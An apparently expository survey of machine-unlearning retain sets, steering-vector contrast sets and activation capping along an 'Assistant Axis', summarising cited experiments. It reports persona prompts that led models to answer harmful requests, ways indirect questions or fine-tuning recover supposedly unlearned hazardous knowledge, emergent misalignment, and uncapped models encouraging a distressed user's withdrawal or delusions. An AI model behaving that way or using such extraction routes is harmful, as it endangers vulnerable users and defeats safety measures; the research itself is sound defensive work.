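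Adding the third input to the retain set reduces the damage there, but the model forgets less. Suppose the loss is the squared prediction at (1, 0) plus the squared changes at the two retained inputs, with λ = 1. The best weights are then 0.32 and 1.24, and the prediction at (0.8, 0.6) falls by 0.4 instead of 0.8. But the model still predicts 0.32 at the input it was meant to forget, and the prediction at (0, 1) rises to 1.24. A real network has many more weights and may be able to separate two related topics that this model cannot.

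The example also shows why the two standards of success can lead to different conclusions. If (0.8, 0.6) was in the original training data, a model retrained on the two remaining inputs would recover both weights and still predict 1 at the deleted input. By that standard, the developer should change nothing. If (0.8, 0.6) was never in the data, the smallest weights that fit the one remaining input, (0, 1), are 0 and 1. The unlearned model then matches the retrained one exactly, and the shift of 0.8 doesn't count as damage.

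### Localized collateral forgetting

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a general version of this result. They use retraining as the standard and call damage that concentrates near the forget set "localized collateral forgetting". For linear regression, they show that gradient ascent on one deleted example raises the squared error on a retained example in proportion to the square of the two examples' overlap. An overlap of 0.8 therefore causes 64% of the extra error that full overlap would.

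They also ask whether training on retained data during unlearning repairs the damage. In an idealized classifier with at least as many parameters as examples, training on all the retained data eventually makes predictions on those examples match the retrained model's. Predictions on new inputs near the forget set can still be wrong. So even if the retain set includes close neighbours and its loss falls to zero, the model can get worse at answering similar questions outside it. Developers therefore need to test on questions they left out of the retain set.

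The main experiment removed half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. Gradient ascent seemed to do little damage on the whole test set, where its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.1% for a retrained classifier. But on test images of couches, its accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained classifier. On the couch images kept in the training data, gradient ascent scored 66.6% and the retrained classifier scored 99.7%.

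Dolgova and Stich attribute much of the damage to the answers that unlearning methods train toward on the forget set. Random labels, for example, conflict with what a retrained model would predict there. They instead trained a small network on retained images and used its predictions as the labels for the deleted ones. The choice of retained images had a large effect on how the finished classifier treated the deleted couches:

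| Images used to train the small network | Accuracy on deleted couches |
|---|---|
| Retained images closest to the forget set | 53.4% |
| Random retained images | 20.0% |
| Retained images farthest from the forget set | 15.9% |
| None (classifier retrained from scratch) | 47.4% |

With the closest images, accuracy on the couches that should have been retained rose to 97.4%. These experiments compare reference data directly, using the same method each time, but they cover only image classifiers and a forget set of similar pictures. Dolgova and Stich note that a more varied forget set might need several small networks.

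### Closer and more varied retain data

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. The closer a retained example was to the forget set in the model's activations, the more the model's answer to it changed after unlearning. They therefore sampled nearby examples more often during training. The closest example gets the largest sampling weight, the weight falls steadily with rank, and every example beyond a cutoff gets a weight of one.

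They tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about well-known people, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. A good result is a low score on forget questions and a high score on retain questions.

| Training | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
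| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, nearby examples more often | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, nearby examples more often | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Only the sampling differs within each pair, so this is the cleanest evidence that closer retain data helps a language model. Retain scores rose about six points with both algorithms but stayed 16 to 20 points below the original model's, and forgetting hardly changed.

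Similarity in form and wording matters as well as similarity in subject. Peleg and colleagues built the SUITE dataset around four topics, including the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its retain questions cover 16 levels of distance from the topic, from the shuttle's earlier flights to other accidents and space missions. Others copy the form of a forget question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") or reuse one of its words, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep.

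*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) separates instance-level unlearning, which removes specific knowledge about a person or thing, from entity-level unlearning, which removes all knowledge of that person or thing. The shuttle's earlier flights belong in the retain set only if the task is instance-level. A developer who wanted to remove all knowledge of the shuttle would put the flights in the forget set.

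To measure the effect of the finer data, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on a coarser version and on the full one, then tested the resulting models on the full set of questions. The coarser version had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related subjects. In the table, GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retain text, NPO treats the forget answers as rejected responses, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method. A forget fact counts as known if the model gives it in answer to any question about it.

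| Method | Forget facts still known, coarse data | Full data | Retain accuracy, coarse data | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Retain accuracy rose for five of the six methods in the full comparison and fell by a point for NPO. GradDiff gained far more from the finer data than JensUn++ did, so careful data can make up for much of a method's weakness. The full version also added new kinds of forget question, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the retain questions.

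Unlearning can also damage how a model handles a single word. With most methods, models trained on the coarse data failed when asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. RMU's output degenerated on any text containing the capitalized word, but not on text with "challenger" in lower case. The word had appeared only in the forget set, so nothing in training distinguished the word from the disaster.

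Using retain data from the wrong subject can reduce a model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) restricted the retain set to language science in one test and to social science in another. Most existing methods lost around 0.15 in accuracy on the retain tests, while the paper's own method kept most of its accuracy. The harm a poorly matched retain set does therefore also depends on the unlearning method.

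### Redirecting activations toward retain text

Ling and colleagues kept Wikitext but changed how the forget loss uses it. RMU moves activations on forget text away from their old positions, regardless of where they end up. Retain-anchored attraction (RA²) pulls them toward activations that the model produces on retain text. It stores 5,000 of these as anchors and pulls each forget token's activation toward the three nearest anchors. A separate retain loss keeps activations at a higher layer close to the original model's on Wikitext.

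| Model | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 66.6% | 50.6% |

The direction of the push accounts for much of this. When Ling and colleagues pushed Zephyr's activations away from the anchors instead, the model forgot roughly as much, but its accuracy after a hazardous question was only 24.0%.

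The advantage is sensitive to the strength of the pull. In one series of runs on Zephyr, raising that strength by a third lowered the average WMDP score from 30.6% to 28.1% but cut accuracy after a hazardous question from 44.6% to 32.6%, not far above RMU's. A developer who tries to remove the last traces of hazardous knowledge may therefore lose most of this advantage.

Adding more Wikitext did not reliably help. Ling and colleagues compared 500 retain examples with as few as 25, repeated so that training took equally long. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25. After a hazardous question, the model trained on 25 examples scored higher, at 51.8% against 41.8%. The comparison leaves out WMDP scores, so that higher score may only reflect weaker forgetting with the smaller set.

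### Retain data that brings the knowledge back

Li and colleagues avoided retain data close to the forget data because it might restore the knowledge they had removed. Later experiments support that worry less than their choice of Wikitext would suggest. When Xu and colleagues sampled nearby examples more often, the forget score changed by at most half a point. In Peleg and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was more complete with closer retain data, although the forget data had also improved.

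Both of those studies removed facts about named people or events, for which it is fairly easy to write a neighbouring question that doesn't give away the answer. Hazardous science is harder to divide. Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge so that the benchmark would not help an attacker. A textbook passage on how viruses replicate could be suitable retain text for introductory virology and still help a model rebuild some of those answers. The TOFU result adds a further difficulty, because a model can infer a fact from text that never states it, and removing every passage that mentions a forbidden keyword would not prevent that.

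A developer who adds close retain data therefore has to test again whether the model still reveals the forget facts, and direct questions are not enough. After training on the coarse Challenger data, Peleg and colleagues' RMU model revealed only 4% of the forget facts in response to direct questions. When indirect questions, which refer to the disaster without naming it, were added, the model revealed 80%. Reverse questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event, showed that all of the forget facts were still in the model.

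Retention tests can mislead in the same way. Some benchmarks test retention on the questions the model trained on. On those, the NPO model scored 76.5% and the original model 27.7%, as though unlearning had improved its knowledge. On new questions at the same distance from the topic, the NPO model scored 20.8% and the original 36.0%. On other facts about the shuttle, none of the six methods scored above 16%, compared with 44% for the original model.

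Later training can also undo unlearning. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored performance on the cybersecurity questions, so their method does not protect a model whose parameters anyone can download. Training on retain data could have a similar effect during unlearning, restoring some of the knowledge the developer is trying to remove.

### Auditing before unlearning

A developer with a limited budget for retain data would like to know in advance where the damage will fall. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten from each of ten topics. They unlearned every set separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three methods, and measured how much the perplexity of other passages rose. For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

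| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 2.9 points |

Damage faded with distance, but accuracy fell almost as much on unrelated topics as on the same topic, so a retain set made up only of close neighbours would leave losses on more distant topics unchecked. Gradient ascent is an extreme case, however, as the other two methods raised perplexity on the forget set itself by no more than 65%.

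Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test passages, where an embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning. On Llama, with the tested topic held out, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.54 to 0.59 across the three methods. Distance alone gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.60. Another part of the paper reports correlations of up to 0.93 for what appears to be the same test, so the accuracy of these predictions is uncertain.

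They suggest using the predictions to decide where to add retain data, but their experiments test only the predictions, not whether the added data would reduce the damage. Dolgova and Stich take one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model, see which groups of retained examples lose the most accuracy, and use the result to decide how many neighbours to include. This requires access to the model's parameters, but it measures the effect on the model directly instead of inferring it from the similarity of texts.

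### Retain data in ordinary fine-tuning

Developers can use the same idea when they add a skill instead of removing one. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal et al., 2025) compared seven ways of using a limited set of examples of good behaviour to prevent this kind of spillover. The examples stood in for all the behaviour a developer would want to keep.

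Mixing the proxy examples into the training data was not enough to prevent misalignment. A KL penalty that held the model close to its original outputs on those examples worked better than more sophisticated methods. This fits Peleg and colleagues' finding that matching the original model preserves more than training on recorded answers. But Azarbal and colleagues still found a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and staying aligned. This may be because, as in the linear example, a penalty on a few examples protects only behaviour that overlaps with them, and holds back learning if they also overlap with the new task.

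## Contrast sets in steering vectors

Like a retain set, a contrast set can have unintended effects, because a steering vector includes every average difference between the contrast set and the examples of the trait. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. When the prompts for an age direction paired young women with old men, moving along that direction changed people's gender as well as their age.

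### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied it to multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and the other does not:

1. Run the model on a question followed by the answer that shows the trait, and record the activations at one layer, at the answer's token.
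2. Do the same with the other answer.
3. Subtract the activations for the other answer from those for the trait answer.
4. Average these differences over all N questions.

As a formula,

v = (1/N) Σ [ a(question, trait answer) − a(question, other answer) ]

This equals subtracting one average from the other. To steer the model, the researcher adds λv to the activations at that layer during the run, and later layers compute from the shifted values. Tan and colleagues varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and added the vector at the last token, while other researchers add it at every generated token.

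Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector is the best fixed shift from the contrast examples to the trait examples. It minimizes the average of

‖ a(trait) − a(contrast) − v ‖²

for the same reason that an ordinary average minimizes squared error. In their tests on seven behaviours, it generally did better than three other ways of computing a vector from the same pairs. On questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, it reached 90% accuracy and the others reached 62% to 82%.

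However, the theorem concerns the dataset, which represents the trait only through its examples. If the answers that show the trait are also longer, the optimal vector includes length, because a vector without it would fit the pairs worse. Im and Li note that the quality of the dataset can limit the result, and that a shift that is best on average may be wrong for a particular input.

### A two-dimensional example

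Suppose activations are a sum of features, each with its own direction. The steering vector is then

v = Σ (average of feature k in the trait examples − its average in the contrast set) · direction of feature k

A feature drops out when its average is the same on both sides, however much it varies within each set.

Take one coordinate for the trait and one for medical content. The trait examples score 1 on the trait and the contrast examples score 0. If 90% of the trait examples are medical and 10% of the contrast examples are, the averages are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and the vector is (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). Its cosine with the trait direction, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a perpendicular one, is

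1 / √(1² + 0.8²) = 0.78

Adding this vector in full moves the model one unit toward the trait and 0.8 units toward medical language. Other splits give:

| Medical share of trait examples | Medical share of contrast set | Vector | Cosine with trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| 90% | 10% | (1, 0.8) | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 1) | 0.71 |

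A dataset can therefore be overwhelmingly medical and still give a clean vector, if both sides are equally medical and the trait has the same direction in medical text as elsewhere. When the sides are unbalanced, a larger unwanted feature distorts the vector more. If medical content shifted activations three times as far as the trait does, the 90/10 split would give (1, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.38 with the trait direction.

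The unwanted feature can also be the answer itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. On the contradiction items, the model had almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed. The vector should therefore represent a preference for one label over the other and have little to do with reasoning. The paper notes that the same confound will arise in any two-way classification task where a model's mistakes fall mostly in one class.

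### What each contrast treats as normal

Even with perfectly balanced topics, a researcher has to choose what to contrast the trait with. For honesty, the contrast could be lies, silence, the model's ordinary answers, or an average over examples of many concepts.

The table uses made-up averages on three coordinates: how truthful a text is, whether it answers the question, and how much it hedges. Honest examples average (1, 1, 0.5).

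| Contrast set | Its average | Resulting vector | Cosine with truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | (−1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0.5) | 0.97 |
| Silence | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Ordinary answers | (0.8, 1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0.3) | 0.55 |
| Average over many concepts | (0.6, 1, 0.3) | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | 0.89 |

A steering vector made by subtracting a model's activations on lies from its activations on honest answers treats answering the question as normal, because both sides do it and it cancels out. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) illustrates an honesty contrast with the question of whether the sky is often blue, where "yes" is honest and "no" is not. The weakness of this contrast is that it ignores how the model already behaves. A model that rarely lies but often overstates its confidence needs a different correction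 from the one this vector supplies.

A neutral contrast set contains neither the trait nor its opposite, and silence is an extreme case. If an honesty vector is computed by contrasting honest answers with silence, it includes the difference between answering and not answering. Adding the vector would make a model more talkative, and subtracting it might make the model go quiet without making it lie. Using ordinary prose as the neutral set causes a milder form of the same problem, because the vector then includes whatever separates statements that can be honest or dishonest from prose in general.

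When honest examples are contrasted with the model's ordinary answers, the steering vector measures honesty relative to the model's current level. If the model is already very honest, the two sets differ little in honesty, and the vector can mostly reflect other habits of whoever wrote the honest examples, such as hedging. The Assistant Axis also uses a model's default behaviour in a comparison, to separate its usual persona from other characters.

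In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector by subtracting average activations on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, from those on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They intended the subtraction to cancel generic assistant behaviour and leave the medical content. To see what the vector contained, they trained a small network to rebuild individual activation differences from 16 components. In Qwen2.5-7B, the components that passed their filters included ones for cell-signalling terms, treatment jargon, framing topics as research findings, and talk of diseases. One component in Llama-3.1-8B mainly made the model use the word "patients".

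So a developer who wanted medical knowledge would also get the style of a research abstract. The effect also varied from prompt to prompt. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses, then measured how similar those concepts were. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate components. Part of the gain comes from filtering, which discards components with inconsistent effects.

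Averaging over many concepts makes whatever they have in common part of the baseline. In the honesty example, the other sets might illustrate courage, kindness and patience, and a warm or earnest tone shared by all four would largely cancel. Adding a set for candour would also cancel some of the honesty, because the two concepts overlap.

The evidence on how broad a contrast should be is mixed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) found that measuring from an average over many concepts worked better than measuring from a neutral set in all three models tested. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that contrasting one attribute with one other gave more specific features in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Neither result covers honesty, but both can be right,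 because a single close alternative may share more incidental features with the target than a neutral set does.

### Planting a topic skew

Xenos and colleagues directly tested how an unbalanced mix of topics affects a steering vector. They chose ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts range from dog training to punctuation. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations, then built two datasets of equal size. The balanced dataset kept the topics in their natural proportions, and the skewed one took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

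They then compared several ways of making a vector. Grand-mean centering subtracts the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. The "oracle" starts from the same vector but removes the part along the topic direction, which requires knowing each example's topic. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), needs no topic labels. It starts from the centered vector and keeps only the directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples.

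A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant to the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails on any of them scores close to zero.

| Method | Balanced set | Skewed set | Cosine with topic direction after skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centering | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
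| Oracle | — | 0.583 | 0, by construction |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The score for centering fell by 46%. A cosine of 0.849 means that 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic, so the researchers were mostly steering toward that topic. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the 90/10 vector's cosine with the medical direction was lower, at 0.62, so the planted topic evidently moved activations further than the concepts did.

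Removing the topic direction restored the score, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the fall. The oracle's score of 0.583 is slightly higher than the score for centering on the balanced set. This may be because natural topic proportions already left some skew, but a gap that small could also be chance.

CCS kept 88% of the score it had on the balanced set. It also beat centering on that set, so not all of its lead on the skewed set should be credited to resisting the topic. It is fairer to compare how much each method lost under the skew, which was about 0.07 points for CCS and 0.26 for centering. The test covers ten concepts and one kind of confound, which the researchers deliberately made large.

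CCS also did better than CAA on the full benchmark, which had no planted skew. On Llama-3.1-8B, CCS scored 0.78 and CAA about 0.31. In a blind comparison of 296 responses, 23 people ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language model had. But much of CCS's advantage depended on choosing the settings separately for each concept. With the same settings for all concepts, it scored 0.61 on Llama. Prompting the model to work the concept into its responses scored 0.97.

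### The same labels, opposite vectors

A careful researcher could spot a topic confound by reading the examples. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much probability the model already assigns to each answer, a confound that isn't visible in the text. They measure it by adding up the probabilities of all responses that give the same answer, or by reading the model's preferences among listed options.

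In their source-alignment experiment, Yu and colleagues computed every vector as the average of correct answers minus wrong ones, but varied the questions. For one vector, they used 80 answer pairs from questions where the model gave the correct answer much more probability than the wrong one. For the other, they used 80 pairs from questions where the model strongly favoured the wrong answer. They did this for two models on school science, social bias and safety questions, and plotted each pair of vectors on the two main directions of variation. In these plots, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, although both were computed as correct minus wrong. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate how opposed two vectors are, so the full vectors may be less opposed than they appear.

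Other experiments in the paper make the explanation more convincing. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which one the model found more probable. Although the classifier had seen no answers labelled as correct, its highest-scoring answer on new science questions was correct 78% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% when they chose by the average log probability of the answer's text.

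They also steered Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. The vector instead favoured whichever answer the model already leaned toward, correct or not. An honesty vector made from true and false answers could fail in the same way, appearing to work on questions the model gets right but strengthening its mistakes on the others.

### Prompts, labels and unreliable effects

The wording around the examples also changes the vector. Braun and colleagues made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they already contained the answer, whether they began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they included five worked examples.

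Vectors made from the same questions with different prompts had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Random choice of examples does not explain this spread, because vectors from two large samples with the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99. Yet all seven kinds of prompt worked about equally well on average. If two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 shared only the trait, in equal amounts, each would have a cosine of 0.26 with the trait direction, and nearly all the rest would come from the prompt. A model may also have several distinct directions that produce the same behaviour, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

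Although the averages were equal, steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better where the activation differences for individual questions pointed in the same direction, which a developer can check before using a vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that no single direction represents well.

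Tan and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets and two models, and found that several vectors moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. To avoid a confound, they had randomized whether the desired answer was option A or B, and "yes" or "no" where that applied, but the strength of steering still depended on the label. Steering worked better for one corrigibility dataset when the desired answer was B, and for a self-awareness dataset when it was A. Balancing the examples removes the label from the average difference, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to the vector equally under every label.

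They also found that vectors carried over best to new prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for developers, who often use steering to get behaviour the model does not normally show.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector that includes extra features should change behaviours besides its target, and most vectors do. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering affects 67 behaviours in three open models. Each vector was made by contrasting prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

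One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made the model either more elaborate, with longer explanations and more initiative, or terser. A contrast set would produce this pattern if its examples were consistently briefer or plainer than the trait examples. But response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so matching the examples for length would probably not remove the pattern.

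Overlap between vectors cannot explain all the side effects either. If it were the only cause, two behaviours would always affect each other in the same direction, because overlap is symmetric. Among the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Some side effects must therefore come from how later layers process the shifted activations. Ong and colleagues used opposite-trait contrasts throughout, so their results do not show how many side effects a better contrast set would prevent.

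### What matched pairs, centering and projection miss

Matched pairs are the simplest remedy. If both answers follow the same question, the question's topic and wording cancel. In the two-dimensional example, matching would put the same share of medical text on both sides and give the vector (1, 0).

Matching cannot remove a difference that comes with the trait. Honest answers may be longer or more hedged than lies to the same question, and the researcher has to notice this to correct it. Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, and their vectors still depended on which answer the model assigned a higher probability. To balance that, a researcher would have to measure these probabilities and include enough questions where the wrong answer is more probable.

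Centering on many concepts removes features that the whole collection shares, such as a common format. It does not remove a feature concentrated in the target's examples, which is why the planted topic did so much damage. The collection can be small. When Xenos and colleagues varied the number of extra concepts in CCS, adding five to ten gave most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, but fell with 50, possibly because a larger pool contains more concepts related to the target.

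Projection can remove a confound that centering leaves behind, but only if the other concepts reveal it. For a direction w, CCS calculates

spread of target examples along w − r · average spread of other concepts' examples along w

where spread is the mean squared distance from the overall average and r sets how heavily the other concepts count. It keeps the highest-scoring directions and discards the rest of the vector.

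Suppose the contrast set in the 90/10 example stands in for the other concepts, and its average for the overall average. Only 10% of its examples are medical, so their spread along the medical direction is 0.09. If CCS keeps one direction at r = 1, the best one is (1, 0.8), which is the contaminated vector itself, so projection removes nothing. At r = 100, the best direction is about (1, 0.09), and the cosine with the trait rises above 0.99. Xenos and colleagues selected penalties ranging from 0 to 300 for individual concepts, so the right penalty is hard to know without testing the steered model.

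With a heavy penalty, projection may discard part of what the researcher wanted to keep if the pool contains concepts close to the trait, such as candour when the trait is honesty. CCS also needs enough examples of every concept to estimate their spread.

Researchers who suspect a particular confound can remove its direction from the steering vector, as the oracle did, or at least measure the cosine similarity between the two. Both methods require labelled examples of the confound. Neither would have helped Tan and colleagues, because they had already balanced the answer labels and the model still responded to steering differently depending on the label.

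## Setting a normal range for a model's persona

A steering vector doesn't determine how far along its direction a model should be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model's activations resemble those of its usual helpful persona, which they call the Assistant, and chose a minimum value for that resemblance. Whenever the resemblance falls below the minimum, their method pushes the activations back up.

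### 275 characters and a default

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. For each role, they combined five prompts telling the model to play it with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. The questions were ones that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A language model judged which responses were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the studied model's activations over those responses for each role.

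For the default, the models answered the same 240 questions with no instructions at all, and again with each of four prompts to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = average on default responses − average of the role averages

The contrast set therefore consists of many characters, weighted equally. As a check, the researchers computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the default responses. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lie at the Assistant end of this direction. The other end includes bohemians in Gemma and Qwen and ghosts in Llama. Poets were among the roles least similar to the default in Gemma and Qwen.

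Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harm. The further a role moved Qwen from the Assistant end, the more often Qwen answered a harmful question in the next turn, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons led to more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

The method that enforces the limit is called activation capping. At each token, it changes a layer's activations as follows:

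h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the threshold. The dot product ⟨h, v⟩ gives the model's position on the axis. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on this position. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The table compares capping with ordinary steering that adds v every time:

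| Activations | Position on the axis | After capping | After adding v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2.6, 1.8), position 3.0 | (2.6, 1.8), position 3.0 |
| (4, 3) | 4.8 | (4, 3), position 4.8 | (4.6, 3.8), position 5.8 |

Both methods correct the first case, but only capping leaves the second unchanged. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says it prefers capping for this reason, because constant steering could damage a model's capabilities. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

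### Where the threshold comes from

To set τ, Lu and colleagues recorded the positions of 912,000 responses on the axis for each model. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving capability.

The pool consists almost entirely of responses to prompts that asked the model for one of the 275 roles or one of a further 240 character traits, such as calm or flippant. The 1,200 default responses used to build the axis would make up only about 0.1% of it. Yet Anthropic's summary describes the result as the normal range "during typical Assistant behavior".

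The score at a given percentile depends on which characters are in the pool. Suppose that consultants and similar characters all score 8 on the axis and theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, all score 2. The 25th percentile is 8 if theatrical characters supply 20% of the responses, but 2 if they supply 30%. A list with more theatrical characters would have produced a looser limit at the same percentile.

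Lu and colleagues also point out that the average default response lies at roughly the 25th percentile, so the threshold is close to the Assistant's typical value. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but capping probably alters many ordinary responses. If default responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold, though most of these would already be close to it and would change only slightly.

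The final choice of percentile was based on test results, so a different set of tests could have led to a different percentile and a different definition of normal.

### Harmful answers and distressed users

To test for harmful responses, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The best capping settings for Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, which Anthropic rounds to "roughly 50%" in its summary. From those starting rates, a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 35% of the prompts producing harmful answers.

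The researchers tested capability on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. The best settings caused no overall loss, and some slightly raised scores. They picked these settings from a large sweep using the same tests, so results on new prompts would probably be somewhat worse.

Models can also leave the Assistant's range without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code kept all three models near the Assistant, while conversations resembling therapy and philosophical conversations about the model's own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues then replayed several troubling conversations with capping on.

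In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The uncapped model promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model still offered support, but encouraged contact with others. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped version identified the messages as signs of serious distress. When a user's delusions grew, the uncapped Qwen reassured the user that their worried family couldn't see the truth, but the capped version did not.

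These examples show that capping can change a dangerous reply, but there are only a few. The user's messages also stayed the same in each replay, so the examples cannot show how a person would have reacted to the capped model. Lu and colleagues do not claim that its answers were the best for a person at risk.

### An English threshold in 30 other languages

All of this calibration used English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

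Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili ones had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili shared a single direction and differed only by that much noise, their cosine would be about 0.93. The smaller set of roles and questions doesn't explain it either, because the English axis built from it had a cosine of 0.964 with the one Lu and colleagues published.

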